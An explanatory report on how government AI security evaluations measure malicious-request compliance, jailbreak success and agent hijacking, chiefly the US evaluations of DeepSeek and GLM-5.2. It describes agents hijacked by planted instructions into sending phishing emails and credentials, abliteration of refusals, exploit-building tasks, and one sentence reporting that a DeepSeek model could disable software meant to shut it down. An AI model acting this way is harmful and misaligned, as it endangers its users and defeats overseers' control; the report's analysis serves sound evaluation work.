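# Malicious-request rates in government AI security evaluations: how they are measured and when they can be compared

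## What a malicious-request rate is and which governments publish one

A malicious-request rate is the share of openly harmful requests that an AI model complies with in a test. The tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts asking for help with harmful acts, such as breaking into a company's network, and a grader decides which answers give that help. Government bodies now run such tests and publish some of the results. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of "overtly malicious requests" when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with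 8 percent for the US reference models. Jailbreaking means wording or framing a prompt so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

The rate is a fraction:

malicious-request rate = responses graded as compliant ÷ malicious requests sent

The denominator of the rate is a simple count, but the numerator depends on judging whether each response complies. Suppose a user says he wants to get into his neighbour's bank account and asks for an email that will trick her into giving up her password. One model declines. A second says only that such emails usually imitate a bank and hurry the reader. A third writes the whole email, addressed to the neighbour and ready to send. Nearly everyone would count the first response as a refusal and the third as compliance. The second could be counted either way, because the model did not refuse but told the user nothing he could not have guessed.

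Suppose that a hundred such requests bring 40 refusals, 35 vague answers and 25 usable ones. A grader who counts only usable answers reports a rate of 25 percent. One who counts everything except refusals reports 60 percent, and one who gives vague answers half credit reports 42.5 percent. The phrase "responded to" in NIST's announcement doesn't make clear which answers CAISI's graders counted.

### Five choices behind the figure

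Besides how to grade responses, a tester has to choose the requests, the attack, the system to test and how to combine the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, describes all five choices in some detail.

For its test of cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests, each a single message with no follow-up. With a set that small, one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. Many computer security tasks are dual-use, meaning that they serve both lawful and harmful ends. A security team may want an exploit for a known software flaw to test its own defences, and an attacker may want the same exploit to break into a network. Refusing the request would deny the security team legitimate help. CAISI avoided this ambiguity by giving every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. However, real attackers can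 hide their purpose, and the test does not cover requests from those who do. Other test-makers have deliberately used ambiguous requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with uncertain uses that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre.

A tester can send the request as it stands, without any attack. CAISI did this, then sent the requests again inside a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 publicly available jailbreaks was most effective on each model. Using one fixed jailbreak on every model would be simpler and would seem to treat them all alike, but the result would depend heavily on which jailbreak the tester picked, because one developer may have trained its model against that exact wording and another may never have seen it.

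A model's name does not fully identify the system tested, because the same model can run behind a company's filters or without them on the tester's own machines. This difference is large enough to discuss separately below.

CAISI used AI models to grade whether each response was "fully compliant". Because a jailbroken model may give a long answer that contains nothing useful, CAISI also used a rubric written for each question to measure how many of the relevant keywords the response contained. Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct. CAISI notes that its companion test on biology assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer can count against a model just as a correct one does.

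The rate also depends on how the tester combines results. Suppose a tester tries two jailbreaks on the same 100 requests, and the model complies with 60 of them under jailbreak A and a different 20 under jailbreak B. The rate is 60 percent if the tester reports the better jailbreak, 40 percent if the tester averages over all 200 attempts, and 80 percent if a request counts when either jailbreak works. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as the share of malicious requests that the model answered. Averaging over several models also hides information. An average of 8 percent over four models could mean that each model has a rate of 8 percent, or that three have a rate of zero and one has a rate of 32 percent.

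### Four measurements that headlines run together

A model's compliance with plain malicious requests is mostly relevant to careless or unskilled misuse by people who try once and give up.

Compliance under a jailbreak measures how often a model helps when someone uses a method for getting around its refusals. The 94 and 8 percent figures are rates of this kind. Without the jailbreak condition, the first becomes a claim that DeepSeek's model helps with 94 percent of malicious requests, which the figure does not support. A model can refuse nearly all malicious requests made plainly and still comply when they come with a jailbreak that anyone can copy from the internet.

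In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sorting a mailbox. A third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. CAISI's test puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, hides the attacker's text among them, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task in part or in full. The user never asks for anything harmful. A carefully trained model may well resist both hijacking and jailbreaks, but resistance to one does not guarantee resistance to the other, and NIST reported the two separately for DeepSeek.

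Capability is whether the model could do the harmful thing competently if it tried. One of CAISI's capability tests gives a model a flawed version of the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Refusals would interfere with this measurement, so CAISI switched off the closed US models' outer safeguards for its capability tests and switched them on for its safeguard tests. The same model can therefore appear in one report in two different states. A model that complies with every request but knows little chemistry is little help to someone trying to make a poison. A skilled model with strict safeguards scores well on malicious requests, but it keeps its harmful skills if those safeguards fail.

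Capability tests are closely related to studies of "uplift", which FedScoop explains as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 2027.

Press coverage of the DeepSeek evaluation shows how easily hijacking and jailbreaking are confused. The headline of TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* could refer to either, and "hack" suggests a break-in, although a person who jailbreaks a model only persuades it to answer. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) accurately described the hijacking comparison. The distinction matters in practice. A firm that wants an assistant to read incoming mail should look first at hijacking, because its own staff are unlikely to ask for malware and strangers are quite likely to send the assistant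 suspicious emails. A regulator worried about what members of the public can extract from a chatbot has more use for the jailbreak rate.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Refusals can come from model-level or system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the model. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitoring that a provider runs around the model. A classifier here is a separate program that checks the request or the draft answer and can block it. Commercial chatbots usually have both kinds of safeguard, and customers often cannot tell which one caused a refusal.

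The difference matters most for open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and alter. A download includes the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones, which run on the provider's servers. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to build new system-level safeguards, and can also remove the trained refusals. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a class of techniques for doing this, and treats its own results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily a model can be misused through prompts. A low malicious-request rate for an open-weight model is therefore a good sign for the model as released, but little evidence about altered copies.

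It also complicates any comparison with closed models. CAISI tested the US models through their makers' cloud services with the system-level safeguards on, as the public would find them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no safeguards added, as a firm hosting its own copy might. People use the models in both of these forms, so the comparison is reasonable for a buyer. But the gap between the two rates reflects both the quality of the refusal training and the presence of filters, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributes. CAISI warns that testing the Chinese models through their developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

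### The bodies that run the tests

CAISI has had three names in three years. According to ExecutiveGov, the Biden administration set it up within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The centre was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that might endanger national security (such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), and look for security vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems.

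The following month the administration published its AI Action Plan. NIST presents the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to the plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. But the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), limits that instruction to the models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Tests of malicious requests fit better under the task of finding vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, which the Commerce Department had already assigned in June. The plan also asks NIST, including CAISI, to write guidelines that other federal agencies can use to evaluate AI themselves.

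CAISI's latest name comes from a change of vocabulary across the federal government. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites and reports, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order defines SI by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term does not narrow the centre's work to future systems smarter than humans. The mandate on the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place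 of "AI".

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), ties the new name to a more focused remit and says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute does much of its work on safeguards with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who let it attack their systems and then fix the flaws it finds. For some tests, it publishes how much effort an attack took, whereas CAISI would publish a percentage.

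The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of Congress. It wrote *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) for Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee. GAO staff posed as ordinary users of four popular chatbots. The report lists what happened on each platform but contains no malicious-request rate.

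National institutes also meet in an international network. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. Beaumont gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network works on shared methods and has published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement.

### Who uses the figures

Buyers, including the federal government, are one audience. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation during purchasing by the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. Private firms are less able to do their own testing, and the trade publication CIO Dive expected them to look to CAISI and NIST for guidance as they adopt AI.

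Legislators have used the results to argue for bans. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the DeepSeek report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Senator Ted Budd cited the same evaluation in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) written after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. He praised the centre for exposing "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The phrase covers both jailbreaks and hijacking, so a business relying on it would still have to find out which of the two it should worry about.

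## The US evaluation of DeepSeek, 2025: 94 percent against 8 percent

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios reported that it was the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of the company's models against leading American ones. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, whose release in January 2025 set off a surge in downloads of Chinese models; R1-0528, an update from that May; and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

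CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST counts 13 of them as performance benchmarks, which leaves at most six for hijacking, jailbreaking and political bias. Some were public, such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. V3.1 scored 40 percent on Cybench and GPT-5 scored 74 percent, according to TechRepublic. CAISI built other benchmarks privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

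The US models used for comparison change from one finding to the next. On performance, NIST compared the best US model with DeepSeek's V3.1. On cost, it reported that one US model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini, did similar work for 35 percent less. On jailbreaking, it compared DeepSeek's R1-0528 with the US reference models as a group. There may be a single US model that beats DeepSeek on all three counts, but NIST's announcement doesn't identify one.

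### The sentence taken apart

The announcement gives the jailbreak result in one sentence, and the 94 percent figure applies only to R1-0528. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 probably did worse, though NIST doesn't explain how it ranked the three. Leading with R1-0528 was therefore fairly generous to DeepSeek. But a company choosing a DeepSeek model for its abilities would have been more likely to install V3.1, which the figure doesn't cover.

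The 8 percent figure is for a group of US models that NIST doesn't list. NIST doesn't call it an average, although that is the natural reading. If so, R1-0528 did not respond to six out of every hundred requests, compared with an average of 92 for the US models.

Both figures depend on "a common jailbreaking technique". The singular suggests that CAISI used the same technique on every model, unlike in its 2026 test of GLM-5.2. If American companies had already prepared their models or filters for it, a less familiar attack would have made those models comply more often. A stronger attack could raise R1-0528's rate by at most six points, but could raise the US rate by as much as 92. A much weaker attack might also have narrowed the gap, by letting R1-0528 refuse more often. The 86-point gap therefore comes from an attack strong enough to overcome R1-0528's refusals but too weak to overcome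 most of the US models'. Such attacks are reasonable to test because anyone can copy them, but the size of the gap applies only to this attack.

NIST gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak. This is probably the most serious omission, because the 94 percent could describe two very different situations. If R1-0528 also complied with 90 percent of the plain requests, the jailbreak made little difference, and a firm offering the model to the public would need protection even against customers who use no jailbreak. If it complied with only 5 percent, its refusals worked until someone used a known trick, and a filter that recognises the trick might remove most of the problem.

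The announcement also leaves out:

- where the malicious requests came from and how many there were
- the name of the jailbreaking technique and the reason for choosing it
- who or what graded the responses, and by what standard
- whether each model ran on CAISI's machines or through a company's service, and with which filters
- the separate rate for each of the seven models

The announcement summarises a longer technical report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which CAISI's later publications cite for details of its methods. Readers who have only the announcement, or a news story based on it, can't fill in the missing details by assuming that CAISI used the same methods in 2025 as in 2026, because its test sets change. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it warned that the new censorship scores were "not directly comparable" with DeepSeek's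 because it had expanded the set of questions. It may have changed its set of malicious requests in the same way.

### Why some reports gave 95 to 100 percent

TechRepublic gave different numbers, reporting that DeepSeek produced detailed harmful outputs in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreak prompts and that US models complied in 5 to 12 percent.

The American figures are consistent with each other. If the four models' rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent, they could average 8 percent, as rates of 5, 7, 8 and 12 percent do.

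The DeepSeek figures are harder to reconcile, because 94 can't be the average of results that all fall between 95 and 100, whether those results are for different models or different kinds of request. The range may cover only R1 and V3.1. Both would then have done slightly worse than R1-0528, which fits NIST's description of R1-0528 as the most secure. Or the range may come from a different measurement. TechRepublic mentions "detailed outputs", and CAISI might have scored detail separately from compliance, as it did for GLM-5.2. The article doesn't specify which models or tests the range covers, so both explanations are guesses.

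The article's details may be unreliable. It describes all seven models as running on "locally run weights rather than vendor APIs", meaning on the tester's own machines and not through the developers' online services. That is possible for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss but very unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose makers do not release the weights, and in 2026 CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If every model really had run without its provider's filters, the 8 percent would measure refusal training alone, and the case against DeepSeek's training would be much stronger than the announcement can support. NIST's 94 and 8 percent are the safer figures to quote for the headline rate, with the model and the jailbreak named.

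### gpt-oss and the objection about filters

If CAISI tested the closed US models with their filters on in 2025, as it did in 2026, those filters might account for most of the gap.

A result for gpt-oss would help to settle this, because it is an American model that, like R1-0528, comes without filters. If gpt-oss had complied with nearly as many requests as R1-0528, filters would probably explain the low US average. If it had refused nearly all of them, DeepSeek's refusal training would be the more likely cause of the gap.

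NIST's announcement gives no separate rate for gpt-oss, but the average sets a limit on it. Suppose that the 8 percent covers all four US models and that each received the same requests:

(gpt-oss + GPT-5 + GPT-5-mini + Opus 4) ÷ 4 = 8 percent

The four rates then add up to 32 percentage points, so the rate for gpt-oss can't exceed 32 percent, and it reaches that level only if the other three models complied with no requests. Rounding could raise the limit to about 34. If TechRepublic's 5 to 12 percent gives the lowest and highest of the four rates, the limit falls to 12. Either way, at least 60 points would separate two open-weight models facing the same attack, and the absence of filters could not explain that difference.

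The calculation works only if CAISI included gpt-oss in the 8 percent average, and it answers the objection only if CAISI ran gpt-oss without added filters. Both conditions are plausible, but the announcement does not confirm either.

At least one critic, Eric Hartford, calls the larger version of gpt-oss, gpt-oss-120b, "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He gives no test results, but he has relevant experience, since he makes models with their refusals removed. His remark need not contradict the limit of 32 percent, because a model can resist a well-known jailbreak and fail against another, and Hartford doesn't name the one he has in mind. NIST also doesn't specify whether CAISI tested gpt-oss-120b or the smaller gpt-oss-20b. If Hartford is right about other attacks, the comparison would still show that R1-0528 gave way to a common technique that gpt-oss mostly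 withstood, but not that gpt-oss is safe from someone willing to try several.

### "12 times more likely"

NIST also reported that, in tests of agent hijacking, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on US frontier models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out users' login credentials.

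The "12 times" hijacking figure and the jailbreak rates come from different tests, but they are easy to confuse because 94 divided by 8 is, by coincidence, also about 12. The hijacking ratio is also given without the underlying rates. Rates of 12 percent and 1 percent would produce the same ratio as 60 percent and 5 percent, but an agent hijacked in 60 percent of attacks is much less secure than one hijacked in 12 percent.

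The individual rates below all come from press coverage of the same evaluation, but they concern different models and harms.

| Figure | What it counts | DeepSeek model | US comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% against 8% | Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | US reference models | NIST |
| 95–100% against 5–12% | Harmful outputs with public jailbreak prompts | Not specified | US models | TechRepublic |
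| 12 times more likely | Following planted instructions | R1-0528 | US frontier models, on average | NIST |
| 37% against 4% | Trying to steal two-factor login codes when hijacked | R1 | US models | TechRepublic |
| 48% against none | Sending phishing emails when hijacked | V3.1 | Leading US model | Daily Security Review |

The last row comes from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. No ratio can be calculated for that row because the US model's rate is zero. The ratio for the login codes is about nine. The "12 times" figure therefore summarises results that differ widely between harms, and a firm deciding whether to connect an agent to its mailbox would learn more from the separate rates.

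News summaries tend to shorten the finding further. GovConExec, a publication for government contractors, wrote of "DeepSeek agents", although the ratio of 12 applies only to agents based on R1-0528, one of the three DeepSeek models. The ratio was probably higher for V3.1, if R1-0528 really was the most secure.

### Political framing

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The trade publication MeriTalk said the Trump administration had ordered the evaluation. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the Chinese models were "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the telecoms company whose equipment the US has spent years removing from its networks.

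Hartford's essay is the fullest attack on the evaluation. He calls it "a political hit piece disguised as science", meant to protect American companies from free competition. Some of his criticism of the framing is fair. "Trailing far behind" is a politician's phrase, and it looks exaggerated next to CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, which put the best Chinese models roughly eight months behind the best American ones. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which is critical of China, attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the US to their cost, ease of customisation and "near-frontier performance". It adds that America lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want.

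Lutnick's boast about the results doesn't change how many requests R1-0528 answered, though. Political pressure could have affected that number only through choices about the test, such as picking a jailbreak known to work on DeepSeek. NIST could have largely dispelled that suspicion by explaining in its announcement how CAISI chose the jailbreak. The staff seem to have been more careful than Lutnick. According to Daily Security Review, they called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, credited V3.1 with improvements over earlier versions, and acknowledged limits in their cost comparison.

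Politics did openly influence which topics CAISI tested. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives because the AI Action Plan called for this measurement. Hartford objects that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. This objection is reasonable for the censorship findings but irrelevant to the jailbreak results.

Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and that a copy running on one's own computer sends nothing to China. NIST's announcement does not claim otherwise. He invites readers to run the model locally and watch their network traffic. This is a good test for a model that only produces text, but it would not catch the problem in CAISI's hijacking test, where the agent used its tools to send credentials to an attacker. A local copy with access to a mailbox could do the same, regardless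 of which country the model came from.

### Private benchmarks

Hartford's complaint that outsiders can't reproduce results from "secret benchmarks" is harder to dismiss. NIST confirms that some of the benchmarks were private, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether the malicious requests were among them. Evaluators have good reason to keep such requests private, because a developer who has the list can train a model to refuse those exact requests, which would lower the rate without making the model any safer. But readers then have to trust that the requests were fair and the grading sensible, which is difficult when the evaluator's own department is celebrating the outcome.

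Cisco, the American networking company, tested the original R1 with requests drawn from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and reported a 100 percent attack success rate. R1 was an older model and the attack was different, so this result doesn't confirm the 94 percent figure, but it makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's weakness was an artefact of CAISI's private materials.

Hartford himself accepts that NIST showed DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than "heavily safety-tuned U.S. models", and he attributes this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. That may well be the cause, but it matters less to a firm choosing a model than the weakness itself.

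### An ordinary weakness of open models

Hartford's most substantial point is that CAISI treated a general weakness of open models as a Chinese one. He asks why it did not test Llama from Meta, Mistral from France or Falcon from Abu Dhabi. He is wrong that CAISI made no comparison with other open models, because it tested gpt-oss, but a single open-weight model is a weak basis for judging what is normal.

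Later work partly supports him. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers. It found high susceptibility across the group, so choosing an open-weight model from an American or French developer doesn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks.

Open weights don't make a 94 percent rate inevitable, however, because developers can train an open model to resist common attacks. In CAISI's 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak and with no filters added. In 2025, DeepSeek either had not trained its models this way or had not done it well.

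Hartford would also have liked a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, from 2020. This would be interesting as history and might show that DeepSeek was repeating a stage its rivals had passed through. But it would be little use to someone choosing between models in September 2025, since GPT-3 was no longer a serious alternative.

NIST wrote that the DeepSeek models' shortcomings "may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and U.S. national security", but the jailbreak rate is much stronger evidence of a risk to developers than to national security. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on R1-0528, its customers can type whatever they like but can't alter the model, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks does much to prevent misuse. A hostile intelligence service can strip the refusals out of any open-weight model, including American ones, so the jailbreak rate hardly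 matters to it. It would also care how capable the model is, and NIST reported that the best US model solved over 20 percent more cyber tasks than V3.1.

### What remains if the critics are right

If half of the answers that CAISI's graders counted against R1-0528 contained nothing useful, its rate would fall to 47 percent, still nearly six times the US figure. If the chosen jailbreak also understated the American models' rate, and a fairer one would have tripled it to 24 percent, R1-0528 would still comply about twice as often. Ordinary disagreements over method could therefore shrink the gap a great deal without removing it. Only an attack that broke the American models almost every time would close the gap, and the announcement gives no information about how they would fare against one.

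The evaluation still shows that in 2025 a person with a widely known jailbreak could get R1-0528 to respond to openly malicious requests almost every time, but would usually fail with the American models as CAISI tested them. A business planning to offer R1-0528 to the public therefore had good reason to add its own filters. Hartford likewise advises developers to test any model they use and to run a separate guard model that screens both prompts and responses.

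The 94 percent figure is also specific to a DeepSeek model from May 2025, so it doesn't describe DeepSeek's current models. Thirteen months after CAISI's evaluation, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group had found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. The group also found that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

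## The US assessment of GLM-5.2, 2026: three measures of one model's safeguards

Z.ai, founded in Beijing as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its hacking skills were close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. UK AISI also found that, at the time of its tests, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. A skilled model can do more harm when it complies with malicious requests, so GLM-5.2's refusals mattered more than a weaker model's would have. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

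CAISI had summed up DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks in one figure, 94 percent. For GLM-5.2, it measured resistance to cyber misuse in three ways.

| Measure | What CAISI sent | What it counted | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 30 openly malicious requests, with and without a jailbreak | Share of responses graded "fully compliant" | Low in both conditions |
| Detail | The same 30 requests | Share of relevant keywords in each response | Often lower with the jailbreak |
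| Refusal during agentic tasks | 10 exploit-development tasks without openly malicious framing | Messages completed before a refusal or block, up to 300 | No refusals |

GLM-5.2 looks well protected when measured by compliance and detail, but unprotected on the exploit tasks. On the web page announcing the assessment, CAISI (2026) began its safeguards findings with the exploit tasks, then added that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. It did not mention there that the model had refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although it had made the equivalent result for DeepSeek one of its main findings the previous September.

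### Openly malicious requests

The 30 requests were for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and payloads (the code an exploit lets an attacker run), sabotage, and evading common security defences. CAISI keeps them private. The 2025 requests seem to have been somewhat different. A writer for the legal site Just Security describes them as requests for help with hacking and online scams, and none of the activities that CAISI lists for 2026 is a scam. The list may be incomplete, but readers comparing GLM-5.2's result with DeepSeek's 94 percent can't assume that both models were given the same requests.

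GLM-5.2 was probably also tested with a stronger attack than R1-0528 was, because this time CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. On the same requests, the best of the 30 gets at least as much compliance as any of the others. GLM-5.2's refusal of most requests is therefore stronger evidence of effective safeguards than the same result against one fixed jailbreak would be.

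All 30 jailbreaks were public, however, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to recognise them, and the result doesn't cover attackers who invent new ones. Each request was a single message, so the result also doesn't cover attackers who work up to a harmful request over a long conversation. CAISI calls the model only "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks.

The assessment also tested hijacking, and public attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. For that test, CAISI chose the best of 31 attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. CAISI doesn't describe a similar split for the jailbreaks, so the best jailbreak's rate may be partly due to chance.

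### A rate without a number

CAISI shows the share of "fully compliant" responses as bars in a chart. In the text, it reports only that GLM-5.2 "complied with a low percentage of requests" and refused most of them. If the model refused at least 16 of the 30 requests, it fully complied with at most 14, or 47 percent, and "low" suggests a good deal less. Measuring the bar could give a more precise figure. If CAISI sent each request once, the share must be a multiple of one-thirtieth, so even a rough measurement should recover the count.

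CAISI reports capability much more precisely than safeguards. An appendix lists GLM-5.2's score on each capability benchmark to one decimal place with a margin of error, such as 21.4 ± 0.9 percent for exploit development, but it includes no safeguard results.

CAISI may have wanted to avoid false precision, a reasonable worry with so few requests. If 3 of 30 responses were compliant, the rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 26 percent. Printing "3 of 30" would have made the small sample obvious and still given readers a figure to quote and check.

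### Counting keywords

CAISI's second measure is the share of a request's relevant keywords that appear in the response. If a rubric has ten keywords and a response contains four, the response scores 40 percent.

CAISI plotted the mean score and the range covering the middle half of the responses. The range is useful because very different patterns can produce the same mean. Thirty vague responses that each contain a fifth of the keywords have a mean of 20 percent, and so does a set of 24 empty refusals and six complete answers. An attacker would much prefer the second set. The compliance rate would also separate the two cases, since it would probably be close to zero for the vague responses and 20 percent for the set with six complete answers.

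The best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's keyword score, possibly because it made the request look more suspicious. A model that declines a plain request may still give some general background containing a few keywords, but it may refuse an obvious trick in one line. In that case neither response would have helped the attacker, so the loss of detail would matter little in practice. Alternatively, the jailbreak may have got the model to answer but made its answers worse, because many jailbreaks make the model play a role or keep to an odd format. The compliance rate stayed low under the jailbreak, so short refusals probably explain more of the drop than poor answers do.

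The importance of the finding also depends on what CAISI meant by the "most effective" jailbreak, which it doesn't define. If it chose the jailbreak that produced the most compliance, another of the 30 might have produced more detailed answers. If it chose the one that produced the most detail, none of the 30 generally produced more detail than asking plainly, which would be a much better result for Z.ai. Either way, an attacker with only the chosen jailbreak would often have got more detail by asking plainly.

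Keywords are a crude measure of usefulness. A refusal contains keywords if it names the requested technique, while a working program or a correct explanation in unusual vocabulary may contain few. These errors partly cancel when a tester compares one model's responses to the same requests with and without a jailbreak. They are more serious when the tester ranks different models, because a model that writes longer responses can score higher without giving more help.

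### Exploit tasks without a stated purpose

The agentic tasks came from ExploitBench, a public Chrome exploit benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI also used to measure capability. Each of its 41 tasks includes an engine with a known flaw and the patch for that flaw. CAISI ran ten of these tasks with each model's safeguards set as in ordinary use, and counted how many messages the model completed before it refused to continue or a safeguard blocked it.

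GLM-5.2 never refused, which CAISI takes as a sign that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive cyber tasks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". On this reading, GLM-5.2 responds more to users' stated intentions than to the tasks they request.

That is plausible, but the tests differed in format as well as framing. Each malicious request was one message with one reply, while an exploit task could run to 300 messages and involved tools. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse mainly in ordinary chat. If so, the model might also build an exploit for a user who openly planned to attack someone with it. CAISI could have separated the two explanations by running each of the ten tasks twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence stating a criminal purpose.

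The average number of messages is also hard to interpret for models that refuse some of the time. A model that immediately refuses five of ten tasks and works on the other five up to the 300-message limit averages 150 messages. A model that works on every task until a filter stops it at 150 messages has the same average, and it may have built much of the exploit by then.

GLM-5.2 attempted the exploits freely but was far from the best at building them. On the full benchmark, with the US models' filters off, it earned about 21 percent of the available capability flags, which mark how powerful an exploit is. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent.

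Faulty test settings can also look like refusals when a tester counts tool calls. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). After the testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, every task was scored. CAISI checked its own set-up for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. A set-up error of this kind can't explain a result of no refusals, but it could make another model look more cautious than it is.

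Whether the result reflects badly on Z.ai depends on who uses the model, because these tasks are dual-use. A security team or a criminal might choose GLM-5.2 because it helps with them. A malicious-request rate measures how a model responds to people who say they mean harm, which few competent attackers would do. GLM-5.2 shows that a model can have a low rate and still help anyone who doesn't reveal their intentions.

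### Sensitive questions in biology

CAISI also tested the models on a private set of biology questions. It calls them "sensitive", not malicious, and doesn't disclose their number or topics. A student or a vaccine researcher might ask a sensitive question in good faith, so the share of these questions that a model answers is not strictly a malicious-request rate, and a lower share isn't always better. CAISI reports no matching test with harmless biology questions, which would have shown how often the stricter models refused those too.

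GLM-5.2 complied with these questions much more often than the US models did, with and without a jailbreak, but less often than the other Chinese models. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the US models' answers. Jailbreaks often reduced that detail, as they had for the cyber requests.

Z.ai may have put more work into cyber refusals, which would explain why GLM-5.2 was strict about hacking and fairly permissive about biology. The difference could also come from the questions, because every cyber request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose and the biology questions may not have. A model that responds mostly to stated intentions would refuse the cyber requests and answer many of the biology questions, even if its developer had treated the two subjects alike. The same tendency would explain why GLM-5.2 helped with the exploit tasks.

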